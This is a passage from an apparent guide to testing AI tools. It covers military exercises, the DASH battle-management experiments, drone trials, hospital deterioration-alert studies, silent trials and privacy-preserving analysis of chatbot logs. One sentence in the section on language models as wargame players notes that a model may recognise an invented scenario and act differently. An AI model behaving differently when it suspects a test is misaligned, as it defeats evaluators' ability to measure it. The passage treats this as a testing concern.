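Few testers can afford their own exercise, so they usually join someone else's. In an opinion piece for C4ISRNET, the former Army engineer officer Tom Maddux proposed a portal that would search military units' training calendars and match developers with suitable exercises. The host will have its own reasons for holding the exercise. In a hospital, for example, a ward sister may want her staff to practise for a winter surge, while the tester wants to see what they do when the tool misses a patient. The tester and the host should agree in writing on the aims, on who may change the scenario, and on what happens to the test if it interferes with the training.

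The tester then schedules the test cases within the exercise, giving each a time, a trigger and someone responsible for setting it off. At 21:10, for example, an actor begins to breathe faster, and a controller holds back the actor's latest readings so that the tool stays silent. Routine patients before and after will keep the staff from guessing which patient is the test case.

Comparing performance with and without the AI takes more care, because people get faster with practice. If a crew runs the exercise first without the tool and then with it, the second time reflects both practice and the tool. Suppose that a crew takes 20 minutes over its first problem, that practice alone would cut the second attempt by 20%, and that the tool really saves 30%. The second attempt, with the tool, takes 20 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 11.2 minutes, so the tool appears to save 44% instead of 30%.

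The remedy is to have half the crews start with the tool. Those crews take 14 minutes with it and then 16 without it. Averaged over both groups, the time is 18 minutes without the tool and 12.6 with it, which gives the correct saving of 30%. The tester should also swap the order of the scenarios, in case one is easier. Alternating the order doesn't help if people learn something from the tool that they keep using without it, so separate groups are safer in that case.

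Someone also has to record what actually happened, the ground truth, independently of the AI and the participants. On the ward, the script sets each patient's condition, and observers with synchronised clocks note who reached the bed and when. In an air exercise, recorders on the aircraft can capture much of the ground truth. If the AI's own log is the only record of the targets, nobody can count the ones it missed.

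Part of the exercise should be free play, in which participants and any opposing team do as they like within the safety rules. Staff may choose not to use the AI, and an opposing team that knows how it works may try to fool it. No two sessions of free play are alike, so evaluators shouldn't average their results with those from the planned cases, but the sessions are a good source of new planned cases.

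The debrief should come soon after the exercise. It helps if participants write their own accounts before the group discussion, because a confident senior colleague can change what everyone else remembers. The tester then goes through the recorded timeline with them and asks why they followed or ignored the AI at each decision and which parts felt artificial.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known cautionary example of conflicting aims is Millennium Challenge, a US exercise in the summer of 2002 that combined live forces with computer simulation. It cost about $250 million and involved about 13,500 people. Congress required the exercise, and the Pentagon's leaders hoped it would support their new ideas about fast, heavily networked warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing "Red" force, which represented a state in the Persian Gulf.

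Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead of using the electronic communications that the American "Blue" side expected to intercept. When he judged that Blue was about to attack, he struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, he sank much of Blue's fleet, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later told Red to expose some of its air defences and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper stepped down as Red commander partway through, and Blue won. According to Micah Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), a history of the exercise, the military acknowledged in its final report that the restrictions on Red had ended up scripting the outcome.

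Restoring the fleet was defensible as training. Thousands of troops had travelled to take part in live drills, and sending them home after the first battle would have wasted most of the money. The organisers' mistake was to treat the rest of the exercise as evidence that the new ideas worked. They could have recorded the first battle as a result, announced a restart, and reported the second part as a training event with a restricted opponent.

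An AI test inside a large exercise can go wrong in the same way even if no one intends to cheat. If the network fails on the first morning, the exercise director will want engineers to fix it so that a few hundred people can continue training. The tester should record the failure before it is fixed, and then record how long it took to restore the network.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force began its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in 2025. Each event lasts two weeks at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then build AI tools to help. They try their software in practice rounds and get comments from the battle managers before a final demonstration, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force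 experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025). No aircraft fly, so DASH is closer to a wargame than to a field exercise.

| Event | Task for the AI | Main reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List the possible actions against something on the battlefield | Teams with AI decided seven times faster, with errors "on par" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Ten AI plans in about 8 seconds, three human plans in about 16 minutes |
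| DASH 3, September 2025 | Produce a full plan with supporting aircraft and other help | 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, and 48% of the humans' |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks, linked together | One captain's team did five or six tasks in the time of one |

In DASH 1, the crews worked without AI first and then faced similar scenarios with it, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Henley writes for the public affairs office of an Air Force command-and-control wing. Because the AI runs always came second, some of the gain may come from practice, although practice alone could hardly make people seven times faster. The crews had also been suggesting improvements to the tools during the sprint, so the result applies to people who had helped shape the software. A crew that had never seen it might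 do worse.

Two accounts of DASH 2 differ on how well the AI performed. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that the software's accuracy was on par with that of humans. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team that ran the event, told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him on the need to keep a human checking them. The errors were subtle, such as a plan he described in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Both accounts could be true, since humans make mistakes too.

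The general's figures imply that the AI produced plans 400 times as fast, not counting the time someone needs to check them. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking 6,000 solutions at 30 seconds each would take 50 hours. A battle manager would look only at the top few, so the test should measure whether those are good. DefenseScoop reported that the companies' task was to produce a ranked list of weapons, which makes it easy to check the top few.

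Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that human planners in the DASH 3 experiment took about 19 minutes and the AI less than one. Seven teams built tools, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley does not identify the judges who decided which plans were valid, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) attributes the evaluation only to "the Air Force". Neither mentions whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. A better procedure would put every plan into the same format, hide its origin and have at least two experts rate it separately.

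The 97% is also the best tool's score. The highest of several scores tends to exaggerate how good a tool is, because the winner has usually been lucky as well. If seven tools each had an 80% chance of producing a valid plan and made 30 plans each, the top score would average about 89%. That much luck can't explain the difference between 97% and 48%, but the Air Force should expect the winning tool to do somewhat worse next time.

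The humans were at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training. They had an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, using unclassified data instead of the real figures they knew. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. This is the opposite of using a golden crew, and it probably makes the AI's advantage look larger than it would be against experienced specialists working on familiar problems.

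Breaking Defense pointed out that the scenario was new to the AI tools too, and Ohlund said both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages. However, the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. If someone has to do that before every battle, the comparison of speed should include the preparation time.

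A more basic limitation is that the 97% figure measures the AI's plans on their own. In the earlier formula, this is *a*, the accuracy of the tool, but a commander needs to know *J*, the accuracy of the final decisions. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a starting point. The next test should compare the plans that teams finally choose with and without the AI, and include the time they spend improving its suggestions.

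The DASH 3 simulation still did not fully include weather, which had caused errors in DASH 2. Organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. This tested whether a crew could replan around a closed runway, but not whether the software would again choose an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

The May 2026 event, called MASH, linked tools from different companies so that the output of one became the input of the next. Errors compound in such a chain. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and an error at any step ruins the plan, only 73% of plans will be right. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the operators as both users and expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. The number and quality of plans rose in the second week, but both the software and the people had improved by then, and the results of the event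 don't show how much each contributed. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund said the analysis was still under way.

At another DASH event, software from the Air Force Research Laboratory measured the crews' work in real time, with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that developers and operators saw these measurements after each run. Such quick feedback helps developers improve a product, but it would be a poor way to choose one unless the Air Force keeps back some scenarios that no developer has seen.

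Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, one of the officers who run DASH, told DefenseScoop that his squadron goes into it expecting to discover things, whereas people go into a test expecting to pass. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out. But he also told Warrior Maven, in *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, that all of the 2025 hypotheses had "turn[ed] out to be true".

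The evidence for a gain in speed is convincing, since no plausible flaw in the design would explain a drop from 19 minutes to one minute. The evidence that AI improves battle managers' decisions is much weaker, and DASH provides almost no evidence about how they would decide in a real war.

### Army planners and uncrewed fighters

The Army is working on similar planning tools for its new command-and-control system, NGC2. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) of the Army Cyber Institute describes a tool meant to let commanders try out courses of action in a simulation during live operations. He reports that early experiments revealed practical constraints as well as potential benefits. The research is still in progress, so it is too early to expect a measured effect on commanders' decisions.

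If a tool of this kind predicts the outcome of a plan with the same simulation that the umpires use to decide the outcome in a wargame, its predictions will look excellent even if the simulation models war inaccurately. The umpires should use a different model, or the Army should compare the predictions with what happens to real units in the field.

The Army has been testing NGC2 with soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado since September 2025, in a series of exercises called Ivy Sting. Engineers can fix problems between exercises, so the software may change from one to the next. Thirty artillery missions spread over five exercises may therefore be six missions with each of five versions, and the tester should check what changed before combining the results.

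On 3 December 2026, Trevithick and Altman reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s had left Nevada for Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida. Both types are Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force has already ordered production batches and wants at least 500 such drones by 2032.

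Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the drones for service, has described modest aims for the exercise. It will be the first live demonstration of the whole chain of steps in an attack, and the first time the drones join a combined force of older and newer fighters. He wants to know whether the radio works and whether the button pilots press to name a target works. He also expects pilots to start building trust in the drones. There are no results yet.

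A similar drone, Boeing's MQ-28, took part in the Valiant Shield exercise in the Pacific earlier in 2026. D'Urso (2026) reported in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that it flew with an F-15EX fighter and joined a trial of refuelling and rearming at a temporary site. Such demonstrations show that these operations are possible. To find out whether drones improve a formation's performance, the Air Force would have to fly comparable missions with and without them, against an opponent free to attack the drones' communications.

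In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, also sees simulations and exercises as the way to build operators' trust. More trust is an improvement only if the drones are trustworthy. Testers should therefore record what pilots do when the drone is right and when it is wrong, and also ask how much they trust it. Pilots may respond differently in real danger. TWZ mentions an earlier Pentagon research programme in which a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

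### Thirty trials without a failure

Suppose the four drones fly thirty missions between them and nothing goes wrong. If the true chance of a failure on each mission is *p*, the chance of thirty clean missions is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*. For *n* clean trials,

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

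With *n* = 30, *p* is 9.5%. A system that fails almost one time in ten would have a one-in-twenty chance of completing the exercise without a failure. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

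If one of the thirty missions fails, the limit rises to about 15%. Testers therefore have to commit to counting a failure before anyone knows what caused it. Otherwise, they may be tempted to blame a loose cable and remove that mission from the record, even though cables will also come loose in use.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If five crews fly six missions each, and the within-crew correlation is 0.2, the design effect from the earlier calculation is 2. The thirty missions then provide about as much information as fifteen independent ones, and the limit is roughly 18%.

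Nobody will hold an exercise with 2,995 missions, but testers can learn more from a small number of trials by staging the dangerous condition. Suppose the ward's network fails on one shift in a hundred. Thirty ordinary shifts have only a 26% chance of including a failure. If the tester instead cuts the network in all thirty and staff reach every patient in time, the chance of missing a patient during a network failure is probably below 9.5%. Since the network fails on 1% of shifts, these failures would lead to a missed patient on fewer than one shift in a thousand.

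That is a much stronger result from the same number of shifts, but it depends on knowing how often the network fails and on the staged failure being like a real one. It also covers only network failure. For causes nobody has thought to stage, the tester has to wait for the application's records from months of ordinary work.

### Language models as players

Wargames are hard to repeat because the experts who play them are busy. If language models could take the experts' places, a tester could run the same crisis a thousand times overnight.

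In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues compared human experts with language models in a wargame. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then responded to the same scenario. The models' choices agreed considerably with the experts' at a high level, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive.

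The models also behaved differently when they decided directly for a whole team than when they first wrote out a discussion among its members. Those discussions were shallow, and the imaginary players agreed with each other far too readily. Telling the models that all the players were pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to their decisions.

That is a serious fault in a substitute player, since wargames are useful largely because people disagree, misread each other and have different temperaments. Van Riper's attack in 2002 came from one unusual general, and an average of many sensible players might never have produced it.

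These models are several generations old. Current ones are far more capable and may well write better arguments and play better moves, but the simulated customers described earlier suggest that greater capability doesn't guarantee that they will play like people. A current model may also work out that the crisis is invented and act differently as a result. A tester who wants to use one as a player should check it like any other simulated user, by comparing its decisions with those of humans who have already played the same game.

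Even a model that fails this comparison can be useful before the game. It can play the scenario a few hundred times to find rules that make no sense or a move that wins every time. It can also suggest attacks on the AI system for a human opponent to consider. But a thousand games between models can only be used to estimate how often models escalate, and they don't count as games between people in the formula for rare events.

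### Safety rules, learning and being watched

Safety rules remove some of the conditions a test most needs. Trevithick and Altman think crewed chase planes must have accompanied the drones to Florida, because American rules restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly. On a ward, a safety nurse would step in if an exercise distracted staff from a real patient. The tester should record every intervention and have experts judge what would have happened without it. If a chase pilot takes control to prevent a collision, the results should include that flight, because it is the most important failure of the week. Cases too dangerous to stage should be tested in the simulator.

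A scripted opponent makes runs comparable, which helps when measuring the effect of the AI, but a system can do well simply because the scripted attacks never target its weak point. It is therefore worth having some runs with scripted opponents and some with free play, and reporting them separately. Opponents with free play also learn. If they discover on Tuesday that a decoy fools the drones, Wednesday's results will be worse although the drones haven't changed, and Wednesday's results are probably the better guide to a long war.

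Participants too learn about the tool and the exercise. By the third evening, the nurses may have worked out that something always happens to the man in bed six. Changing the order of the cases and bringing in some new staff each evening makes such learning easier to detect.

Finally, people behave differently when others are watching. The nurses in the vital-signs study seldom thought that an observer had affected them, but those observers only took notes. In MASH, the people who had written the software sat behind the people evaluating it, and senior officers often visit large exercises. A nurse will probably answer every alert if three engineers are watching her. Moving the engineers to another room is easy, and comparing response times in the exercise with those on the same phones in an ordinary week would show how much the exercise had inflated the tool's results.

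## Passive data collection inside the fielded application

Passive data collection means recording what users and the system do during normal work, without asking the users to do anything extra. On the invented ward, the phones can time every response in an ordinary week with no engineer present. The method suits rare events, because a ward that uses the tool all year will go through network failures and bad winters that nobody would stage. A 2023 article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine urged the US Department of Defense to build such recording into its future AI systems. The recording would cover how people use the systems, what the systems output, what users think of the output and, if possible, what happens afterwards.

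### Designing the log

The tester starts by choosing the questions, because they determine what the application has to record. For the ward, the tester might ask whether the alert reaches a nurse in time, what she does about it, whether she was right, and which sick patients the tool missed. A record of alerts leaves out the missed patients, so the application also has to store the scores of all patients who never set off an alert.

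The next step is to choose which events to log. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) lists what a hospital can log for different kinds of AI. For a deterioration alert, the hospital can log the risk estimate, the delivery and acknowledgement of the alert, what the clinician did and how soon, and what happened to the patient. For software that drafts text, such as replies to patients' messages, it can log whether the clinician accepted the draft, what kind of edits she made and how long she spent on it.

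Each event needs a definition precise enough for two programmers to record it the same way. "Opened" could mean that the phone lit up or that somebody tapped the alert. Active time is even harder to define. The review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 58 articles that measured active time in a record system, and only 34 of them defined active use or cited a definition. Some relied on a measure from Epic that uses a five-second threshold to identify inactivity. A nurse who reads a trend for twenty seconds without touching the screen may be recorded as idle for most of that time.

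The log also has to link every event to the model version, the alert threshold, the ward, the shift and the staffing. Otherwise, if the developer updates the model in the third week, the tester will average the results of two different tools without knowing it. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) describes a trial of CONCERN, the warning system that looks for signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping. The researchers had planned to release a new version every three months, in case nurses began to document differently because of the tool. An interim check at the first site suggested that the model didn't need updating, so they kept one version throughout. They also logged the tool's failures, counting an error whenever an eligible patient didn't get a new score each hour. The few errors came from a fault in a web service.

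Finally, someone has to check the log against what happened. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to predict which patients would miss their MRI appointments at a Zurich hospital. The scheduling system held 300,862 status changes for 48,024 appointments, but no simple record of who had turned up. The team's first method for inferring attendance from the status changes reached only 59% agreement with records collected by hand. They used 164 hand-checked appointments to correct the method and kept another 165 to validate it, and agreement rose to 99.7%. Without the check, they would have trained the model on outcomes that were often wrong.

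Direct observation also has gaps. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared the log with observers' timings of 101 clinic visits. The average differences were small, but the observers recorded staff logging in and out in only about three-quarters of visits, while the log recorded every one. However, the log contains nothing that happens away from a screen. On the ward, an observer could spend a few shifts, including some at night, noting when the phone buzzed and when a nurse reached the bed.

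### Reading a single entry

Here is one invented alert from the ward's log.

| Field | Entry | What the tester may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Version and setting | Model 2.3, alert at 30% risk; night shift, one assistant short | Which other alerts are comparable |
| Reading taken and entered | 01:30 and 02:10 | The tool worked from data 40 minutes old |
| Score | 41% at 02:10 | The patient was over the threshold as soon as the data arrived |
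| Alert shown | 02:11 | The network and the phone worked |
| Alert opened | 02:19 | Nobody tapped the alert for eight minutes |
| Response | "Seen, no action", four seconds after opening | Nobody studied the trend on this screen |
| Next reading | 02:50 | Somebody measured the patient well before the next four-hourly round |
| Outcome | Intensive care at 06:40 | The patient did get worse |

The nurse may have been tired and dismissed a correct alert, or she may have been at the bedside at 02:05, called the doctor from the ward telephone, and cleared the alert because she already knew. The early reading at 02:50 fits the second explanation better, but the application doesn't record calls from the ward telephone, so the log can't show which happened. If the nurses share phones, it can't even show who closed the alert.

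A quick acceptance is just as ambiguous, since it may come from well-founded trust or from haste. Poursoltan and colleagues make this point about drafted text, where minimal editing may mean that the draft was accurate or that the clinician barely read it. The tester can separate the two by having experts judge a sample of outputs without seeing how users responded. If nurses accept 95% of the correct outputs and 94% of the wrong ones, they are not checking, even if each acceptance looks sensible. If they accept 95% of the correct outputs but only 40% of the wrong ones, their speed is much less worrying. The earlier formula for joint performance requires these two acceptance rates.

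The experts are necessary because users make mistakes too. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted quality measures from hospital records. When the AI and the human reviewers disagreed, the reviewers were wrong nearly half the time. A tester who counted every override as an AI error would have overestimated the AI's error rate in those cases by roughly a factor of two.

The application could also ask the nurse why she dismissed an alert. The collection would then not be strictly passive, but a one-tap question after one alert in twenty would take her very little time. The tester would also have learned about the call to the doctor this way.

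### Illness that nobody looked for

A log contains an outcome only if someone found out what it was. Suppose the tool flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of them are ill. Staff then check a random 90 of the 900 unflagged patients and find that nine are ill.

| | Flagged | Unflagged, checked | Unflagged, not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 90 | 810 |
| Known to be ill | 60 | 9 | Nobody knows |

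The log now contains 69 ill patients, and the tool flagged 60 of them, so it appears to have caught 87%. But only a tenth of the 900 unflagged patients were checked. If one in ten of the 900 is ill, the group probably includes about 90 ill patients, and the tool caught 60 of 150, or 40%.

With *T* as the number of ill patients the tool flagged, *U* as the number of unflagged patients, *n* as the number of those whom staff checked and *k* as the number they found to be ill,

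share caught = *T* / (*T* + *U* × *k*/*n*)

The estimate is rough because it rests on only nine patients. The true share of ill patients among the unflagged could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, which would mean the tool catches between about 27% and 55% of ill patients. Even the top of that range is far below 87%. Checking fewer unflagged patients makes the tool look better. If staff had checked none, the log would have shown 60 ill patients, all of them flagged, and a catch rate of 100%.

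The calculation works only if the unflagged patients who are checked are a random sample. If nurses check the 90 who look worst, the nine cases they find might be nearly all the cases among unflagged patients, and the true figure could be close to 87% after all. The application should therefore select the patients at random.

Outcomes also change once staff act on the alerts. Suppose nurses reach half of the 60 ill patients early enough to keep them out of intensive care. If the logged outcome is admission to intensive care, only 30 of the 100 alerts will look correct, instead of the 60 that would have without the nurses' help. The tool would appear less accurate because its alerts had helped patients. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that such a change is easy to mistake for a decline in the model itself.

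### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data, but the people doing the work don't see its output. They can't act on the output, so it can't change the outcomes, and they don't come to depend on the tool before the tester knows whether it works.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a silent trial at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images kept out of training, but 0.50 on new patients in the clinic, which is no better than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney in the clinic.

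The researchers first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and had a different balance of left and right kidneys. Giving the model age and side as extra inputs raised the score to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before feeding them in raised the score of the image-only version of the model to 0.84.

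They had found that fix by experimenting on the silent trial's data, so they needed new patients to test it. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, where it scored 0.92. It still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery, partly because the team had chosen a threshold that would miss few kidneys that did need it.

A silent trial can't show whether using a tool improves outcomes. McMahon's team built a model to predict missed MRI appointments and ran it silently for 13 months, covering 5,882 appointments. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over that time, partly because the mix of appointments had changed, but it still predicted absences better than chance. A staff member then phoned 274 high-risk patients to remind them, while 460 others got no call. Of the patients who were called, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of those who weren't.

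Among the patients who answered the telephone, 18.4% missed the appointment, compared with 26.7% of those who didn't answer. The calls may not explain this difference, because people who pick up the telephone may also be better at keeping appointments. The main comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers assigned patients at random only on days when someone was making calls, and put everyone into the control group on other days.

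Published silent trials have concentrated on the model. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them from 2015 to 2025. They overwhelmingly reported technical scores, and far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients at the time. They also paid relatively less attention to how people would interact with the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that silent trials have no formal guidelines and that the leader of the project behind the review wants to make the trials mandatory. Requiring them seems sensible for a warning tool, provided hospitals don't treat a pass as proof of benefit.

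The team also needs to decide beforehand what to do if the silent tool flags a patient nobody is worried about. If they tell the nurse, the tool is no longer silent, but ignoring a strong warning would be hard to defend if it turned out to be right. One compromise is to have a doctor outside the ward see the most extreme scores, and to report the results for those patients separately.

After a silent trial, the hospital can turn on the tool in one place at a time. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, began with one hospital in May 2023. It added three more later that year, choosing hospitals with differently staffed response teams, and adjusted the system based on staff feedback before expanding further.

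Staged release also produces better evidence if the tester randomizes the order in which wards get the tool, which is called a stepped-wedge design. Every ward gets the tool eventually, but on any given date the tester can compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) planned a study of this kind in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system* because concurrent events can distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

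A hospital can also send alerts to staff in some wards and withhold them in others. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in New York in which the software created alerts for two groups but sent staff the alerts for only one. The tester then knows which patients in both groups set off an alert. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

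### Three hospital studies

Three studies of live warning tools show how much the results depend on the comparison. Two cover the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

| | Stanford | RWJBarnabas | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Patients just above and just below the alert threshold | High-risk patients before and after the launch | Hospital units with and without the tool, chosen at random |
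| Patients | 963 | 23,132 | About 60,000 |
| Main result | Emergencies down by 10.4 percentage points | Deaths down from 23.1% to 18.6% | Deaths of 0.55% with the tool and 0.95% without |
| Main doubt | Whether it holds for patients far from the threshold | What else changed | Which part of the programme helped |

At Stanford Hospital, a deterioration score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who then met to work through a checklist. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression discontinuity design, on the reasoning that patients who peak at 64 and at 66 are nearly alike, except that only those at 66 set off an alert. The study fitted one line to the rate of emergencies (calls to the response team, transfers to intensive care or cardiac arrests) below the threshold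 and another above it, then measured the gap between the lines at 65.

The gap was 10.4 percentage points in favour of the alert, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1, so the benefit could be very small or very large. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the interval began to include zero. The alert had no clear effect on deaths. *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration* (Armitage, 2024), Stanford Medicine's own interview about the study, reports the result as "a 10.4% decrease", which is not the same as a fall of 10.4 percentage points.

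In the most convincing part of the study, Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to anyone. If something other than the alert made patients scoring above 65 do better, the gap should have appeared there too. Instead, the estimate was 2.7 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance.

One weakness is that the outcome depends on when staff decide to call the response team. If the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may see no need to call, and the log will contain one fewer emergency even if the patient is just as ill. Transfers to intensive care alone fell by an estimated 7.5 points, but the interval included no effect.

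RWJBarnabas compared death rates before and after it introduced the same index. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and that the odds of death fell by 18% after adjustment for the patients' risk. The raw percentages imply that the odds fell by about 24%, so differences between the patients seem to account for roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement, though adjustment can correct only for recorded differences.

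It also can't remove the effect of other changes in the hospitals. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker* (Southwick, 2026), RWJBarnabas's chief medical officer said the group had reorganised its response teams so that a full team was available at all hours. That change might save lives without any AI. Response-team calls rose from 25.3% of high-risk patients' stays to 37.5%, which either the AI or the reorganisation could have caused. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts. The study has the advantage of covering a wider range of settings than Stanford's, whose result comes from four wards in one hospital. According to *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026), the 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals included large academic centres and non-teaching community hospitals.

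CONCERN has the strongest design. Rossetti explains that its model uses what nurses do beyond the routine. A nurse might take a patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy requires every six, or hold back a heart drug because the pulse is lower than usual for that patient. Colleagues rarely look at the notes in which nurses record their worries about patients, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. CONCERN turns the pattern of nurses' actions into a green, yellow or red mark on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in.

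The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two health systems to have the marks or not. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% with the marks and 0.95% without, or one fewer death per 250 patients. A new staffing policy or a mild winter should have affected both groups about equally, so neither plausibly explains the difference. Many patients moved between units during their stay, so the researchers had to drop a planned analysis by unit. If some patients experienced both kinds of unit, the true effect may be larger than the trial found. The units with CONCERN also got training and a good deal of attention, so the trial supports the whole programme, not the model alone.

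Patients in the CONCERN group were about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* presents this as a sign of timely care, whereas at Stanford, fewer transfers counted as success. A transfer can mean that staff acted early or that they acted too late, so a tester should commit to one interpretation before seeing the data, or use deaths as the main outcome, which the CONCERN trial was large enough to do.

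The Epic index isn't especially accurate. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters, and NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, outperformed the Epic index. At their high-risk thresholds, the Epic index typically gave one hour's warning and NEWS gave eight. If the index did help at Stanford, much of the benefit probably came from the conversation that the alert started between nurse and doctor. A hospital that used the same software without that conversation might see no benefit.

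Comparing patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they ignored would be easier, since both are already in the log, but it can exaggerate the benefit of acting. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* made this comparison in 2,906 patients. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of the alert, and in 2.07% of the rest. A patient whose heart stopped twenty minutes after the alert, before anyone came, would automatically have been counted in the second group. The percentages correspond to about 15 and 31 arrests, so a handful of such patients would account for much of the difference.

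### Learning from chatbot conversations

Companies that run chatbots have far larger logs than any hospital, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. Analysts therefore try to study conversations without reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Clio system does this. A language model notes the topic and other features of each chat, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar chats, discards small groups (fewer than 50 chats, for instance), and has a model grade the privacy of each group's summary from 1 to 5. *CLIOPATRA* studies how someone could still extract private information from the summaries, so these layers reduce the risk but don't remove it.

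Microsoft used a different set of precautions for *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of conversations with Bing Copilot. Automatic filters removed telephone numbers, email addresses and similar details before the researchers received the data. Language models then classified the conversations, and the researchers analysed only the classifications and simple measures such as sentence length. They published no figure based on 200 users or fewer. This threshold protects users' privacy well, but it would also hide a dangerous failure that affected only thirty of them. A company looking for rare failures needs a separate process in which a few authorised people can examine individual cases.

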